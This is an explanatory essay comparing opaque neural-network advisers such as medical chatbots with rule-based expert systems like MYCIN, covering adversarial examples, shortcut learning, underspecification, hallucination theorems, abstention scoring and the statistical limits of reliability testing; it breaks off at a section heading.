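# Opaque neural networks as professional advisers: how robust they are, and how they compare with rule-based expert systems

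## Neural networks, expert systems and what it means for an adviser to be robust

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights adjusted on data, whereas an ordinary program follows instructions that a person wrote. Most commercial AI now runs on neural networks. Chatbots are language models, which are large networks first trained to continue text and then tuned to answer questions and carry out tasks. Engineers call neural networks opaque, or black boxes, because people can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow how the network gets from one to the other. An expert system is an older kind of program that gives advice by applying explicit, human-written knowledge, usually if-then rules, to the facts of a case. In the 1970s and 1980s, many researchers expected expert systems to advise doctors, lawyers and lenders. People now take many of the same questions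 to language models, and it is an open question whether an opaque program is robust enough to answer them.

Many people and a lot of money already depend on how robust neural-network advisers are. On July 23, 2026, OpenAI began opening a ChatGPT health service to American users that can draw on their medical records. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT. The company also warns that the chatbot sometimes gets things wrong, and tells users to check important information and take medical decisions to their own doctor. In November it announced more tools for healthcare organisations, including software agents that operate other programs and, according to OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*, improved clinical answers. A firm that sells such a product, or builds its own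 on top of one, has to vouch for advice without being able to check step by step how it was produced. It relies instead on tests, monitoring and the good sense of the person receiving the advice.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The program turns each token of the question into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Some layers move information between positions in the text, so that the numbers for a pronoun can reflect the noun it stands for, and others transform the numbers at each position. All of this is arithmetic with the model's weights, and a large model has billions of them. The last layer gives the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next.

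To set the network's weights, a training program shows it a stretch of real text, takes the probability *p* that the network gave to the token that came next, and computes a penalty, −log *p*. The penalty is 1.61 if *p* is 0.2 and 0.69 if *p* is 0.5. The program then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Later rounds of tuning reward the answers that human raters or automatic graders prefer. Nobody has to enter a rule about which drug treats which infection, and any medical or legal knowledge the network has is spread across the weights.

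To answer a question, the program draws one token from the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the whole calculation again, until it draws a token that marks the end. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one. Even at a temperature of zero, answers are not fully repeatable. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that rounding in computer arithmetic depends on the order of operations, which changes with the load on the server. One different token early on can change the rest of the answer.

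Nothing in this loop checks whether a sentence is true, so the model can hallucinate, meaning it can produce a fluent but false statement, such as a citation to a court case that does not exist. Many products therefore add retrieval, in which software fetches documents for the model to use and cite in its answer.

Some of the opacity is trade secrecy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the weights of their leading models, so a hospital that buys access sees only questions and answers. A contract or a law could change that, but judging by models whose weights are public, most of the opacity would remain. *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* examines five models with four techniques and finds that one of them, Meta's Llama 3.3-70B, processes most medical knowledge in the first half of its layers. This finding is far too coarse to explain why a particular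 patient received a particular piece of advice.

Reading the network neuron by neuron works no better. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that a single artificial neuron typically performs many unrelated functions. Researchers think this is partly because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Complexity alone therefore makes the model opaque even to the company that built it, and the customer faces secrecy as well.

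### How an expert system produces an answer

An expert system stores facts and rules in a knowledge base, separate from the inference engine that applies them to a case. A forward-chaining engine starts from the known facts and applies every rule whose conditions they meet, adding each conclusion to the facts until nothing new follows. A backward-chaining engine starts from a question, finds the rules that could settle it, and treats each condition of those rules as a further question. If no rule can supply a fact, the engine prompts the user for it.

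Researchers at Stanford built MYCIN in the 1970s to identify the bacteria behind severe infections and recommend antibiotics. It chains backward over a rule base that grew to about 500 rules, according to van Melle in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*. DENDRAL, an earlier Stanford program that worked out chemical structures, could use its rules forward because its input was a mass spectrum, a single piece of data that narrowed the search from the start. MYCIN had no comparable data for infections. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* explains that backward chaining also suited busy physicians, because the program prompted them for the information it needed and they could usually answer in one word.

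Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, print part of a consultation about a bacterium from a patient's blood. MYCIN has asked fourteen questions and is trying to establish what the organism is. For that it needs the organism's family, and Rule 037 can supply it. In plain words the rule runs:

> If the organism is gram-negative (it does not hold the dye in a standard laboratory stain), is rod-shaped, can live with or without oxygen, and did not infect the patient in hospital, then there is strong evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family of *E. coli*.

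Three of the rule's four conditions already hold, so question 15 is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. If the physician types WHY before answering, MYCIN prints its current goal, the three conditions it has established, the one still open, and the rule's number. Typing WHY again shows the reason for that goal, which is that Rule 003 uses the organism's family to determine its identity. The physician can type HOW to see the basis for something already established. For the conclusion that the organism can live with or without oxygen, MYCIN cites Rule 027, which gave that conclusion a weight of 0.8 and gave 0.2 to the alternative that the organism lives only without oxygen. For the stain, MYCIN replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

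MYCIN takes these replies from a log called the history tree, which stores each goal, the rules the program tried, and the condition on which a rule failed. The log also covers conclusions that MYCIN did not draw. In an example from van Melle, the program excluded streptococcus because Rule 033 requires a round organism and this one was not round.

The weights are certainty factors, which run from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). MYCIN multiplies the certainty of a rule's least certain condition by the rule's own factor. Suppose the stain, the shape and the physician's answer that the infection did not come from the hospital each have a certainty of 1, while the oxygen finding has 0.8. If the rule's factor is also 0.8, the conclusion gets 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A second rule with 0.5 in favour of the same family would raise this to 0.64 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.64) = 0.82. If the family later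 proves wrong, an expert can find the bad entry among these few and rewrite it, usually without affecting the other rules.

The trace also has gaps, which MYCIN's builders openly acknowledged. One rule was not to give the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. As Clancey explains in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, the drug settles in developing bone and permanently blackens the teeth, but the system contained none of this, so MYCIN could cite the rule but not justify it. It also could not justify the order of its questions, which often depended on the order in which someone had typed in the rules. Clancey found that physicians, too, very often could not explain rules they believed and followed. Nor does a readable trace guarantee good advice. MYCIN did well in a small test against Stanford physicians, but its rules covered only one narrow subject.

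### The same case in a language model

If the physician types the same facts into a chatbot in their own words and asks which organism is likely, the model splits the text into tokens, runs them through its layers, and may give a high probability to the first token of "Escherichia". The physician can inspect the question and the answer, while the provider can inspect the token probabilities and every number in every layer. Either can change one fact, such as the shape of the organism, and see whether the answer changes. But neither will find an entry corresponding to Rule 037 that an expert could read, dispute and replace.

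The physician can ask the model why it gave its answer. It will probably write a good explanation, including the medical reasons that MYCIN lacked; a current model can easily explain the link between tetracycline and teeth. But it generates the explanation token by token, just as it generated the answer, and has no equivalent of MYCIN's history tree, which was a true record of how the system reached its conclusion. The model's explanation may or may not match the computation that led to the answer, and the physician cannot tell which from the text alone.

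Researchers have begun to recover parts of a neural network's reasoning from the network itself. Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a more readable stand-in for parts of the network, built from 30 million "features" that often correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how these features affected one another. When the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the trace ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features in the original model and switched on those for California. The model's answer changed to Sacramento, which is decent evidence that it had used Texas as an intermediate step.

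Lindsey and colleagues also traced a medical case, which *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes. The patient's details activated a feature for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, alongside features for a rival diagnosis, disease of the biliary system. The pre-eclampsia feature made the model more likely to ask about disturbed vision, one of the condition's symptoms. This looks much like a chain of rules, but the case was selected from the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. A physician could not have obtained this explanation during a consultation by typing WHY.

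### Five properties that a single score runs together

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right on a fixed set of cases. Reliability is how consistently a system gives acceptable answers across the cases it handles in use. Robustness is how well performance holds when the input, its wording or the population of cases changes. Distribution shift is a difference between the population of cases a system was trained or tested on and the one it handles in use, as when a model that did well on examination questions is used to answer worried parents. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Severity is how much harm an error does.

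Rabanser and colleagues measured most of these. For consistency, they ran each task five times and scored it (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successes. Five successes out of five score 1, and so do five failures, since both are predictable; three successes out of five score 0.04. For robustness to wording, they divided accuracy on paraphrased instructions by accuracy on the originals, so a fall from 90% to 72% scores 0.8. They tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on web research and simulated customer service. Accuracy had risen much faster than reliability. Calibration had improved noticeably, but consistency stayed low, and many models that handled broken tools well still did worse when a request was reworded. The same distinctions apply to medical and legal advice, but the scores do not, because none of the tasks involved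 either.

Two imaginary advisers show how much a shared accuracy can hide. Each answers the same 1,000 health questions and gets 950 right.

| | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that cause a needless appointment | 50 | 45 |
| Errors that keep an emergency at home | 0 | 5 |
| Stated confidence | 60% on 100 answers (60 right); 99% on 900 (890 right) | 95% on all 1,000 |
| Harm, at 1 per needless appointment and 1,000 per missed emergency | 50 | 5,045 |

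Adviser B does about a hundred times the harm. In its five grave errors, it advised less urgent care than the case required (under-triage). The weight of 1,000 is arbitrary, but any weight that reflects the seriousness of a missed heart attack gives the same ranking. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes this pattern of mostly benign failures and a few catastrophic ones as common among AI agents.

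Both advisers are well calibrated. B claims 95% confidence in every answer and is right 95% of the time, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust because it is the same for good answers and bad. Adviser A can practise abstention, which means declining to answer or passing the case to a person when its confidence is too low. If A hands over the 100 answers it rates at 60%, 10 errors remain among the other 900. No confidence threshold can separate B's less reliable answers from the rest in this way.

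### Informing a professional, advising a layperson, deciding alone

How robust an adviser has to be depends on what happens to its advice. MYCIN's designers meant it to inform physicians, and wanted it to show enough of its reasoning for them to decide whether to follow its advice. OpenAI's tools for healthcare organisations are also for people who work in medicine. A doctor can notice that a dose is ten times too high, but experiments are needed to find out whether a tired doctor does.

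Health in ChatGPT advises laypeople, who often have no independent way to spot an error. They also choose which facts to mention and may leave out the one that matters, whereas MYCIN would have asked for it. The danger here is false reliance, which means following wrong advice, especially when one's own first answer was right.

A system decides alone when its output takes effect without human review, as when software rejects a loan application or renews a prescription. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy, because a person who reviews the output can catch errors. They write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. A layperson sees the adviser's output before acting on it but may be unable to review it, so for hard questions the adviser is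 closer to deciding alone than the product's label suggests.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show that some kinds of error should be expected under stated assumptions, but not how often they occur in a particular clinic. Testing statistics show how low a failure rate a given number of test cases can support, provided those cases resemble the ones in use. The history of expert systems shows how advisers with readable rules fared, mostly on narrow tasks. Tests of models alone, often on vignettes (short written cases used to test doctors or models), measure what a model does once somebody has picked out the relevant facts. The results apply to the model tested, which its maker may since have replaced. Experiments with users also include the mistakes people make when they leave things out or trust the wrong answer, though usually in an invented case with nothing at stake.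 Trials in working services come closest to measuring the outcome that matters, but each covers one product in one setting. Court records and incident reports prove that particular failures happened and often show how, but they cannot give a rate, because nobody counts the consultations that went well.

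## Why theory expects trained networks to make errors that are hard to foresee

Training adjusts a network's weights until the average penalty on a large set of examples is low. Many different sets of weights can achieve this, and a low average does not determine how any of them will handle an input unlike the examples. In 2017 Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, said in Scientific American's *Demystifying the Black Box That Is AI* that deep neural networks "can be really good but they can also fail in mysterious ways". Theorists can now explain several of these failures fairly well, and can often use the explanations to identify the kind of question a network will get wrong, but seldom the particular answer it will give.

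### Adversarial examples: small changes that add up

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that they could make an image classifier mislabel a picture by altering it so slightly that people could hardly see the difference. They searched for the alteration that most increased the network's error. A second network, trained on different images, could also mislabel the same altered picture. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

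An ordinary test averages the penalty *L*(*x*, *y*) over inputs *x* with right answers *y*. The worst-case loss allows an opponent to add a small change η to each input first:

> worst-case loss = the largest value of *L*(*x* + η, *y*), over all η in which no single number exceeds ε in size

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) builds a training method on this quantity. An inner step looks for the most damaging change to each example, and an outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the damage. Any resulting protection covers only the kinds of change the designers specified in advance.

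*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that even a simple linear model can have this weakness. Such a model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. An opponent who can change each input by up to ε lowers the score most by moving every input by ε, down if its weight is positive and up if its weight is negative. With *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, the score falls by ε*mn*.

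A greyscale image of 100 × 100 pixels has *n* = 10,000 brightness values, which here run from 0 to 1. An ordinary image file stores 256 levels of brightness, about 0.004 apart. If every weight has size 0.1, moving each pixel one level in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 0.004 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 4. A score of 2 would fall to −2, which lowers the probability given by the usual logistic formula from 88% to 12%. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel and typically shift the score by only 0.04, so a test with slightly noisy images would not reveal the problem.

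The error rate of a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% when Goodfellow and colleagues altered the images. The changes were much larger than in the example above, up to a quarter of the brightness range, but people could still read the digits easily. Opacity does not cause this weakness, because the model has one weight per pixel and anyone can inspect them all. A neural network in the same study got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training on altered digits cut its error rate to 17.9%, but its average confidence in the remaining mistakes was still 81.4%.

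Researchers dispute whether the same arithmetic explains deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a network's output bends more along the harmful direction than along random ones, which contradicts the idea that networks fail because they are too nearly linear. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models that accept images remain vulnerable to small changes in those images. Under strong attack, accuracy on questions about images was 11.7% higher on average for models built with an image-reading component already hardened against such changes than for existing models with a hardened component plugged in.

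These results give no error rate for ordinary consultations, because a patient who describes her symptoms honestly is not searching for the worst possible input. They matter when someone gains from a wrong answer, such as a claimant who sends an altered photograph to an insurer's software. Keeping the weights secret makes it harder to find an alteration that works, but the claimant may be able to find one using a different network, since Szegedy and colleagues found that images altered to fool one network often fool others.

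### Shortcuts and distribution shift

A network can also fail without an opponent, because the cases change. It may have learned a shortcut, which is a cue that goes with the right answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) grouped many such failures under this name. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) recounts that image-recognition networks have labelled the same object differently in different surroundings because they used the background or texture.

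Suppose a hospital trains a network to find pneumonia on chest X-rays, and half of the training patients have the disease. Staff used a portable scanner for 90% of the patients with pneumonia, who were often too ill to leave their beds, and for 10% of the others. A shadow on the lung appears in 85% of the patients with pneumonia and 15% of the rest. A network that used only the scanner type would be right 90% of the time, with an average penalty of 0.33. One that used only the shadow would be right 85% of the time, with an average penalty of 0.42. Training reduces the average penalty, so it favours the scanner type over the shadow.

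A network that combines the two cues does better still, and it passes any test on patients from the same hospital. If the cues are otherwise unrelated, the odds of pneumonia for a patient there with clear lungs and a portable scan are 9 × 0.15/0.85, or about 1.6 to 1. That is a probability of 61%, so the network reports pneumonia despite the clear lungs. At a second hospital that uses portable scanners for everybody, it will report pneumonia in every patient. If one patient in five has pneumonia, four reports in five will be wrong. In an expert system, a physician could have found and removed such a rule.

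More training data helps only if it breaks the link between the cue and the answer. Another million X-rays from the first hospital would reinforce the shortcut, whereas a few thousand from the second would weaken it. Language models learn from far more varied material than any hospital's archive, which should remove many simple shortcuts, but they are still sensitive to shift. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists prompts that differ substantially from the training text among the common sources of error. Many of the models that Rabanser and colleagues tested did worse even when a request was only reworded, which is about the mildest shift there is, though shortcuts were not necessarily the cause.

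### Underspecification: equal scores, different behaviour

In the X-ray example, the training data led the network to the wrong cue. Often the data do not determine a single solution. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on held-back test cases but behave differently in use. Their examples included medical imaging and predicting clinical risk from health records.

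For example, suppose a lender's files record each applicant's income twice, once from the employer (*e*) and once from the applicant (*d*), and the two figures agree in every past case. A model that estimates income as *w* × *e* + (1 − *w*) × *d* gives the same answer on every file whatever the value of *w*. Then a self-employed applicant arrives with *e* = 0 and *d* = 60,000. The estimate is 0 if *w* is 1, 30,000 if *w* is 0.5, and 60,000 if *w* is 0. All these values fit the past files equally well, so the random numbers from which training started may have determined which one the model uses. Testing the model on more files of the same kind would not reveal the problem, so someone has to think of including self-employed applicants in the test.

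The models make identical predictions on every available case, so comparing their errors does not help here, though it exposed the more dangerous of the two imaginary advisers. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) proposes measuring the problem by training several models that are required to differ and counting how many still fit the data. It concludes that minimising average training error cannot guarantee good performance on new kinds of cases, and that designers have to supply further information about the task. The lender could do so by requiring proof of any income that no employer has confirmed.

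Much of this evidence comes from networks built for a single task. Testing a leading language model in the same way would mean paying to train it many times, so it is hard to say how much such models could differ when trained on the same data. Even so, when a provider replaces one version of a model with another, equal benchmark scores are weak evidence that the new version will give a firm's customers the same advice as the old one.

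### Hallucination and facts that appear once

The mechanisms described so far apply to all neural networks. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) identified one that is specific to models that generate text. Some facts, such as birthdays, are arbitrary, and nobody can work them out from other facts. Kalai and Vempala prove that a model that imitates its training text well will make false claims about such facts at a predictable rate, even if the text contains no errors.

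The proof uses a method of Alan Turing's for estimating the chance that the next observation will be new. In a large sample, this chance is roughly the share of observations that occurred exactly once. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. Then about 20% of further birthday statements would concern people whose birthdays are not in the text. A model that imitates the text well will produce such statements about as often. Human writers mostly get those dates right, but the model has no information about them and 364 wrong dates to choose from, so it should be wrong in about 20% of its birthday statements.

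The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues extends the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". With probability of at least 99%,

> error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where *s* is the share of training examples whose question appears only once with an answer, *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers available to any question, *N* is the number of training examples and δ is miscalibration. For birthdays, with *s* at 20%, *E* at 364, *N* at 100 million and δ at zero, the error rate must be at least 18%. With only a million examples the formula guarantees just 7.7%, so it has force only for large collections. It cannot be improved much, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated procedure whose error rate is barely above *s*.

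Here, a model is calibrated if text to which it assigns more than a certain probability appears about as often in its output as in the training data. This is different from having stated confidence that matches its share of right answers.

The theorem explains why models seldom get the capital of a country wrong, since every capital appears many times in the training data. By the same reasoning, a model used as a professional adviser should be less likely to be wrong about the standard dose of a common drug than about the filing fee of one small court. But the theorem gives no reason to expect invented references, because a published article usually appears on its author's web page, in catalogues and in other articles' notes, and a leading judgment appears in many later ones. Models have nevertheless invented references often enough for this to become a notorious kind of hallucination, so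 it must have another cause.

### Telling valid answers from invalid ones

A more general theorem in the 2025 paper relates writing to judging. Imagine an examination in which half of the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. To make a language model sit it, the examiner counts a statement as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is now the number of possible errors. The theorem is

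> error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − *V*/*E* − δ

where *V* is the number of valid statements. If *V*/*E* and δ are small, a model that misjudges 10% of the statements must make errors in nearly 20% of what it writes.

The factor of two comes from the make-up of the examination. Each false statement has a weight of 1/(2*E*) there, but a model that accepts the statement writes it with a probability of more than 1/*E*, at least twice that weight. Rejected valid statements lead to errors less directly. A calibrated model produces low-probability text about as often as such text appears in the training data. Valid statements with such low probabilities are too few to account for that share, so most of it must be errors.

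This theorem also covers errors that don't involve rare facts. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, when the correct answer is 1. The model receives the word as a few tokens, which makes its letters hard to count. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the word out letter by letter before answering and got it right. A better model can avoid errors of this kind, but better reasoning cannot help a model find a birthday that was never recorded.

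Limited memory may explain the invented references. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) consider a model that has seen every fact it will need and only has to tell these facts from everything else. They prove that if true statements are a tiny minority of the plausible ones, accepting all the true statements while wrongly accepting a share *f* of the false ones takes about log₂(1/*f*) bits of memory per fact. Keeping that share to 1% takes 6.6 bits per fact, keeping it to one in a million takes 20, and accepting no false statements would take unlimited memory.

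Guo and Li also show that when memory is limited and training uses a logarithmic penalty for errors, as it does in language models, the best strategy is to give high confidence to every fact and exactly the same confidence to some falsehoods. They found this tendency in small networks trained on random strings and in larger language models tuned on book numbers. At the theoretical optimum, no confidence threshold could separate those falsehoods from the facts. Checking them against a catalogue would still work, because the catalogue does not have to fit into the network's weights.

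### Why guessing pays

Later tuning could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue in the same 2025 paper that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

They propose to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer and to state this in the question. For a model that is right with probability *p*, the expected score of answering is

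> *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* − *t*. Answering therefore raises the expected score only if *p* is greater than *t*.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
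| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

If a wrong reassurance about chest pain does 1,000 times as much harm as a right one does good, the confidence threshold for giving one is 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%. Few benchmarks use anything close to such a rule. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave essentially no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave a little.

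The same 2026 paper compares two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, many of them obscure. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but if each error loses a point, it scores −0.56 and GPT-5-mini scores −0.05. When told that only correct answers counted, GPT-5-mini guessed too and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the first test had come from declining to answer.

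Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple remedy on four larger models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged the answers inconsistent. For GPT-5, wrong answers fell from about 44% of the questions to 14%, while right answers fell from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the remedy. The result also suggests that the optimum Guo and Li describe is too pessimistic for these models, since comparing two answers caught most of GPT-5's errors.

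Without the remedy, all four models had negative scores when the penalty stated in the question was 3 or 9. A negative score at a penalty of 9 means that fewer than 90% of the answers given were right, although under the instructions an answer was worthwhile only if it was more than 90% likely to be right. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. These queries date from February 2026, and newer models have since appeared. The questions were also trivia, so the result is a reason to test whether a medical or legal adviser abstains when it should, but not an estimate of how often one fails to.

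### What the theorems assume

The bound for facts seen once applies to a model that has completed only the first stage of training, in which it learns to imitate text. The bound assumes that the model is calibrated, in the special sense that it matches the statistics of ordinary text. Later tuning can break this calibration, and it should, because a model that never makes an error cannot match those statistics for facts it has not seen.

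Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. They found that in Kalai and Vempala's setting, hallucination depends on "innovation", the probability that a model produces a statement absent from its training data. A model that innovates will very probably hallucinate, whether calibrated or not, and more training data alone will not prevent this. But the setting treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true, so a correct deduction from well-known facts counts as no more likely to be true than an invented birthday. Because much good professional advice consists of such deductions, the result applies much better to an adviser's recall of specific facts than to its reasoning.

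None of these results rules out abstention. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program never hallucinates if it answers only from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and otherwise says "I don't know". Such a program would be of little use to most patients, so the difficulty is to abstain rarely and on the right questions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the logic is sound. The article concedes that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer.

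Retrieval and outside checking are also available as remedies. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model should misreport a document in front of it, since a checker can compare the output with the source and discard what does not match. Summarising a contract that the client has supplied therefore differs from recalling a judgment from memory. Retrieval does not prevent every error, because a search can find nothing, and a model tuned on the usual scoring rule still raises its expected score by guessing in that case.

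### What "inevitable" means

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use the theory of computation to reach a stronger-sounding conclusion. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that their argument is a diagonal one. A simple version numbers all possible language models and all prompts. It then defines the right answer to prompt 1 as something model 1 does not output, the right answer to prompt 2 as something neither model 1 nor model 2 outputs, and so on. Model 7 is therefore wrong on prompt 7 and every later prompt, and every other model fails in the same way.

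The true function in this argument is constructed so that no model on the list matches it, and nobody has shown that medicine or law resembles such a function. Xu and colleagues also define hallucination as any disagreement with the true function, so even "I don't know" can count as one. Infinitely many errors may still be a tiny share of all answers. A model that fails on one prompt of each length fails infinitely often, but with a vocabulary of 1,000 words there are a billion three-word prompts, and the model fails on only one of them. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a version of the impossibility result and argues that, with enough good training data, the probability of encountering such an error can still be negligible.

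The taxonomy concludes that developers should aim to reduce and manage hallucination, using retrieval and human oversight. This is sensible advice, but the theorem does little to support it. A language model with a fixed library attached is still a computer program, so the diagonal argument applies to it too. The argument also applies to MYCIN, so it gives a hospital no reason to prefer written rules to a neural network.

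## How much testing shows that an adviser is dependable

Theory does not give an error rate for a particular adviser, so a hospital or law firm has to measure one. It usually starts from an average score, which is a poor measure of rare, grave errors. Suppose a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice in one consultation in 1,000. A test of 1,000 typical cases has a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of containing no such error. One such error would lower the score by only 0.1 percentage points, while chance alone moves a score of 95% by about 0.7 points from one set of 1,000 cases to the next. Yet if the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT health questions each week got dangerous advice at that rate, it would reach 300,000 of them, even if each asked only once.

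### The rule of three

Let *p* be the probability of a grave error in any one case. If the cases are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them without an error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the largest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this chance to 5%:

> (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a system makes no errors in *n* cases, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher than that, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases would be less than 5%.

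| Cases without a grave error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

If the adviser makes one error in *n* test cases, the upper bound on its error rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester would need about 47,000 cases to support a claim that the rate is no more than 1 in 10,000.

Only cases where the error was possible count towards *n*. If 1,000 test cases include 20 emergencies and the adviser recognises all of them, the upper bound on missed emergencies is 14%. One headline about AI triage rests on four emergency vignettes, and an adviser that recognised all four could still miss half of all emergencies. The test cases also have to resemble the ones in use, so answering 30,000 examination questions without error puts no bound on the error rate for questions from worried parents.

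Somebody also has to recognise the errors, and at five minutes a case, marking 30,000 answers would take a doctor 2,500 hours. Quicker marking can miss most of the failures, as Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) found in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. They set AI agents to work on simulated business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims, and had a program compare the final records with the correct ones. In 81% of nearly 80,000 failed attempts, the agent had changed the records and ended the conversation normally, so a marker who checked only for those two things would have passed those attempts.

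### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered a flight system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. One copy would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, on average before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running side by side, engineers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. Finding and fixing faults during testing does not shorten it enough to make it practical. For one experimental program, Butler and Finelli projected that exposing the last fault would take 42 years at 1,000 test inputs a minute.

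A clean record also says less about the future than people tend to assume. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, took an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and sees it run for a time *t*₀ without failing. For this observer, the chance that it runs for a further time *t* without failing is

> *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

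After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is 1,000/2,000, or 50%. The same formula holds approximately for consultations. After 10,000 test cases without a grave error, the chance that the next 100,000 consultations contain none is 10,000/110,000, or 9%. An observer who starts out more confident will reach a higher figure, but most of it will come from that initial confidence and not from the test.

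Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems where about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running. No feasible test would find most of these faults. Safety engineers accept this limit. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but includes a warning that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

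These arguments concern how little can be inferred from a clean record, so they apply to neural networks as much as to the hand-written programs they were first made about. But nobody expects a doctor or a chatbot to make fewer than one grave error in a billion consultations, and a large provider could collect and mark 30,000 cases. For comparison, Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidelines did not let designers assume a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. A plant that needed a lower rate had to have separate protection as well.

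For advice, the separate protection might be a doctor or a second model that reviews the first model's answers. If each model misses one emergency in 100 and they fail independently, both miss only one in 10,000. But in experiments, separately written programs tended to fail on the same difficult inputs. If the same unusual symptoms cause both models to fail, together they could miss as many as one emergency in 100.

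### Running the same case many times

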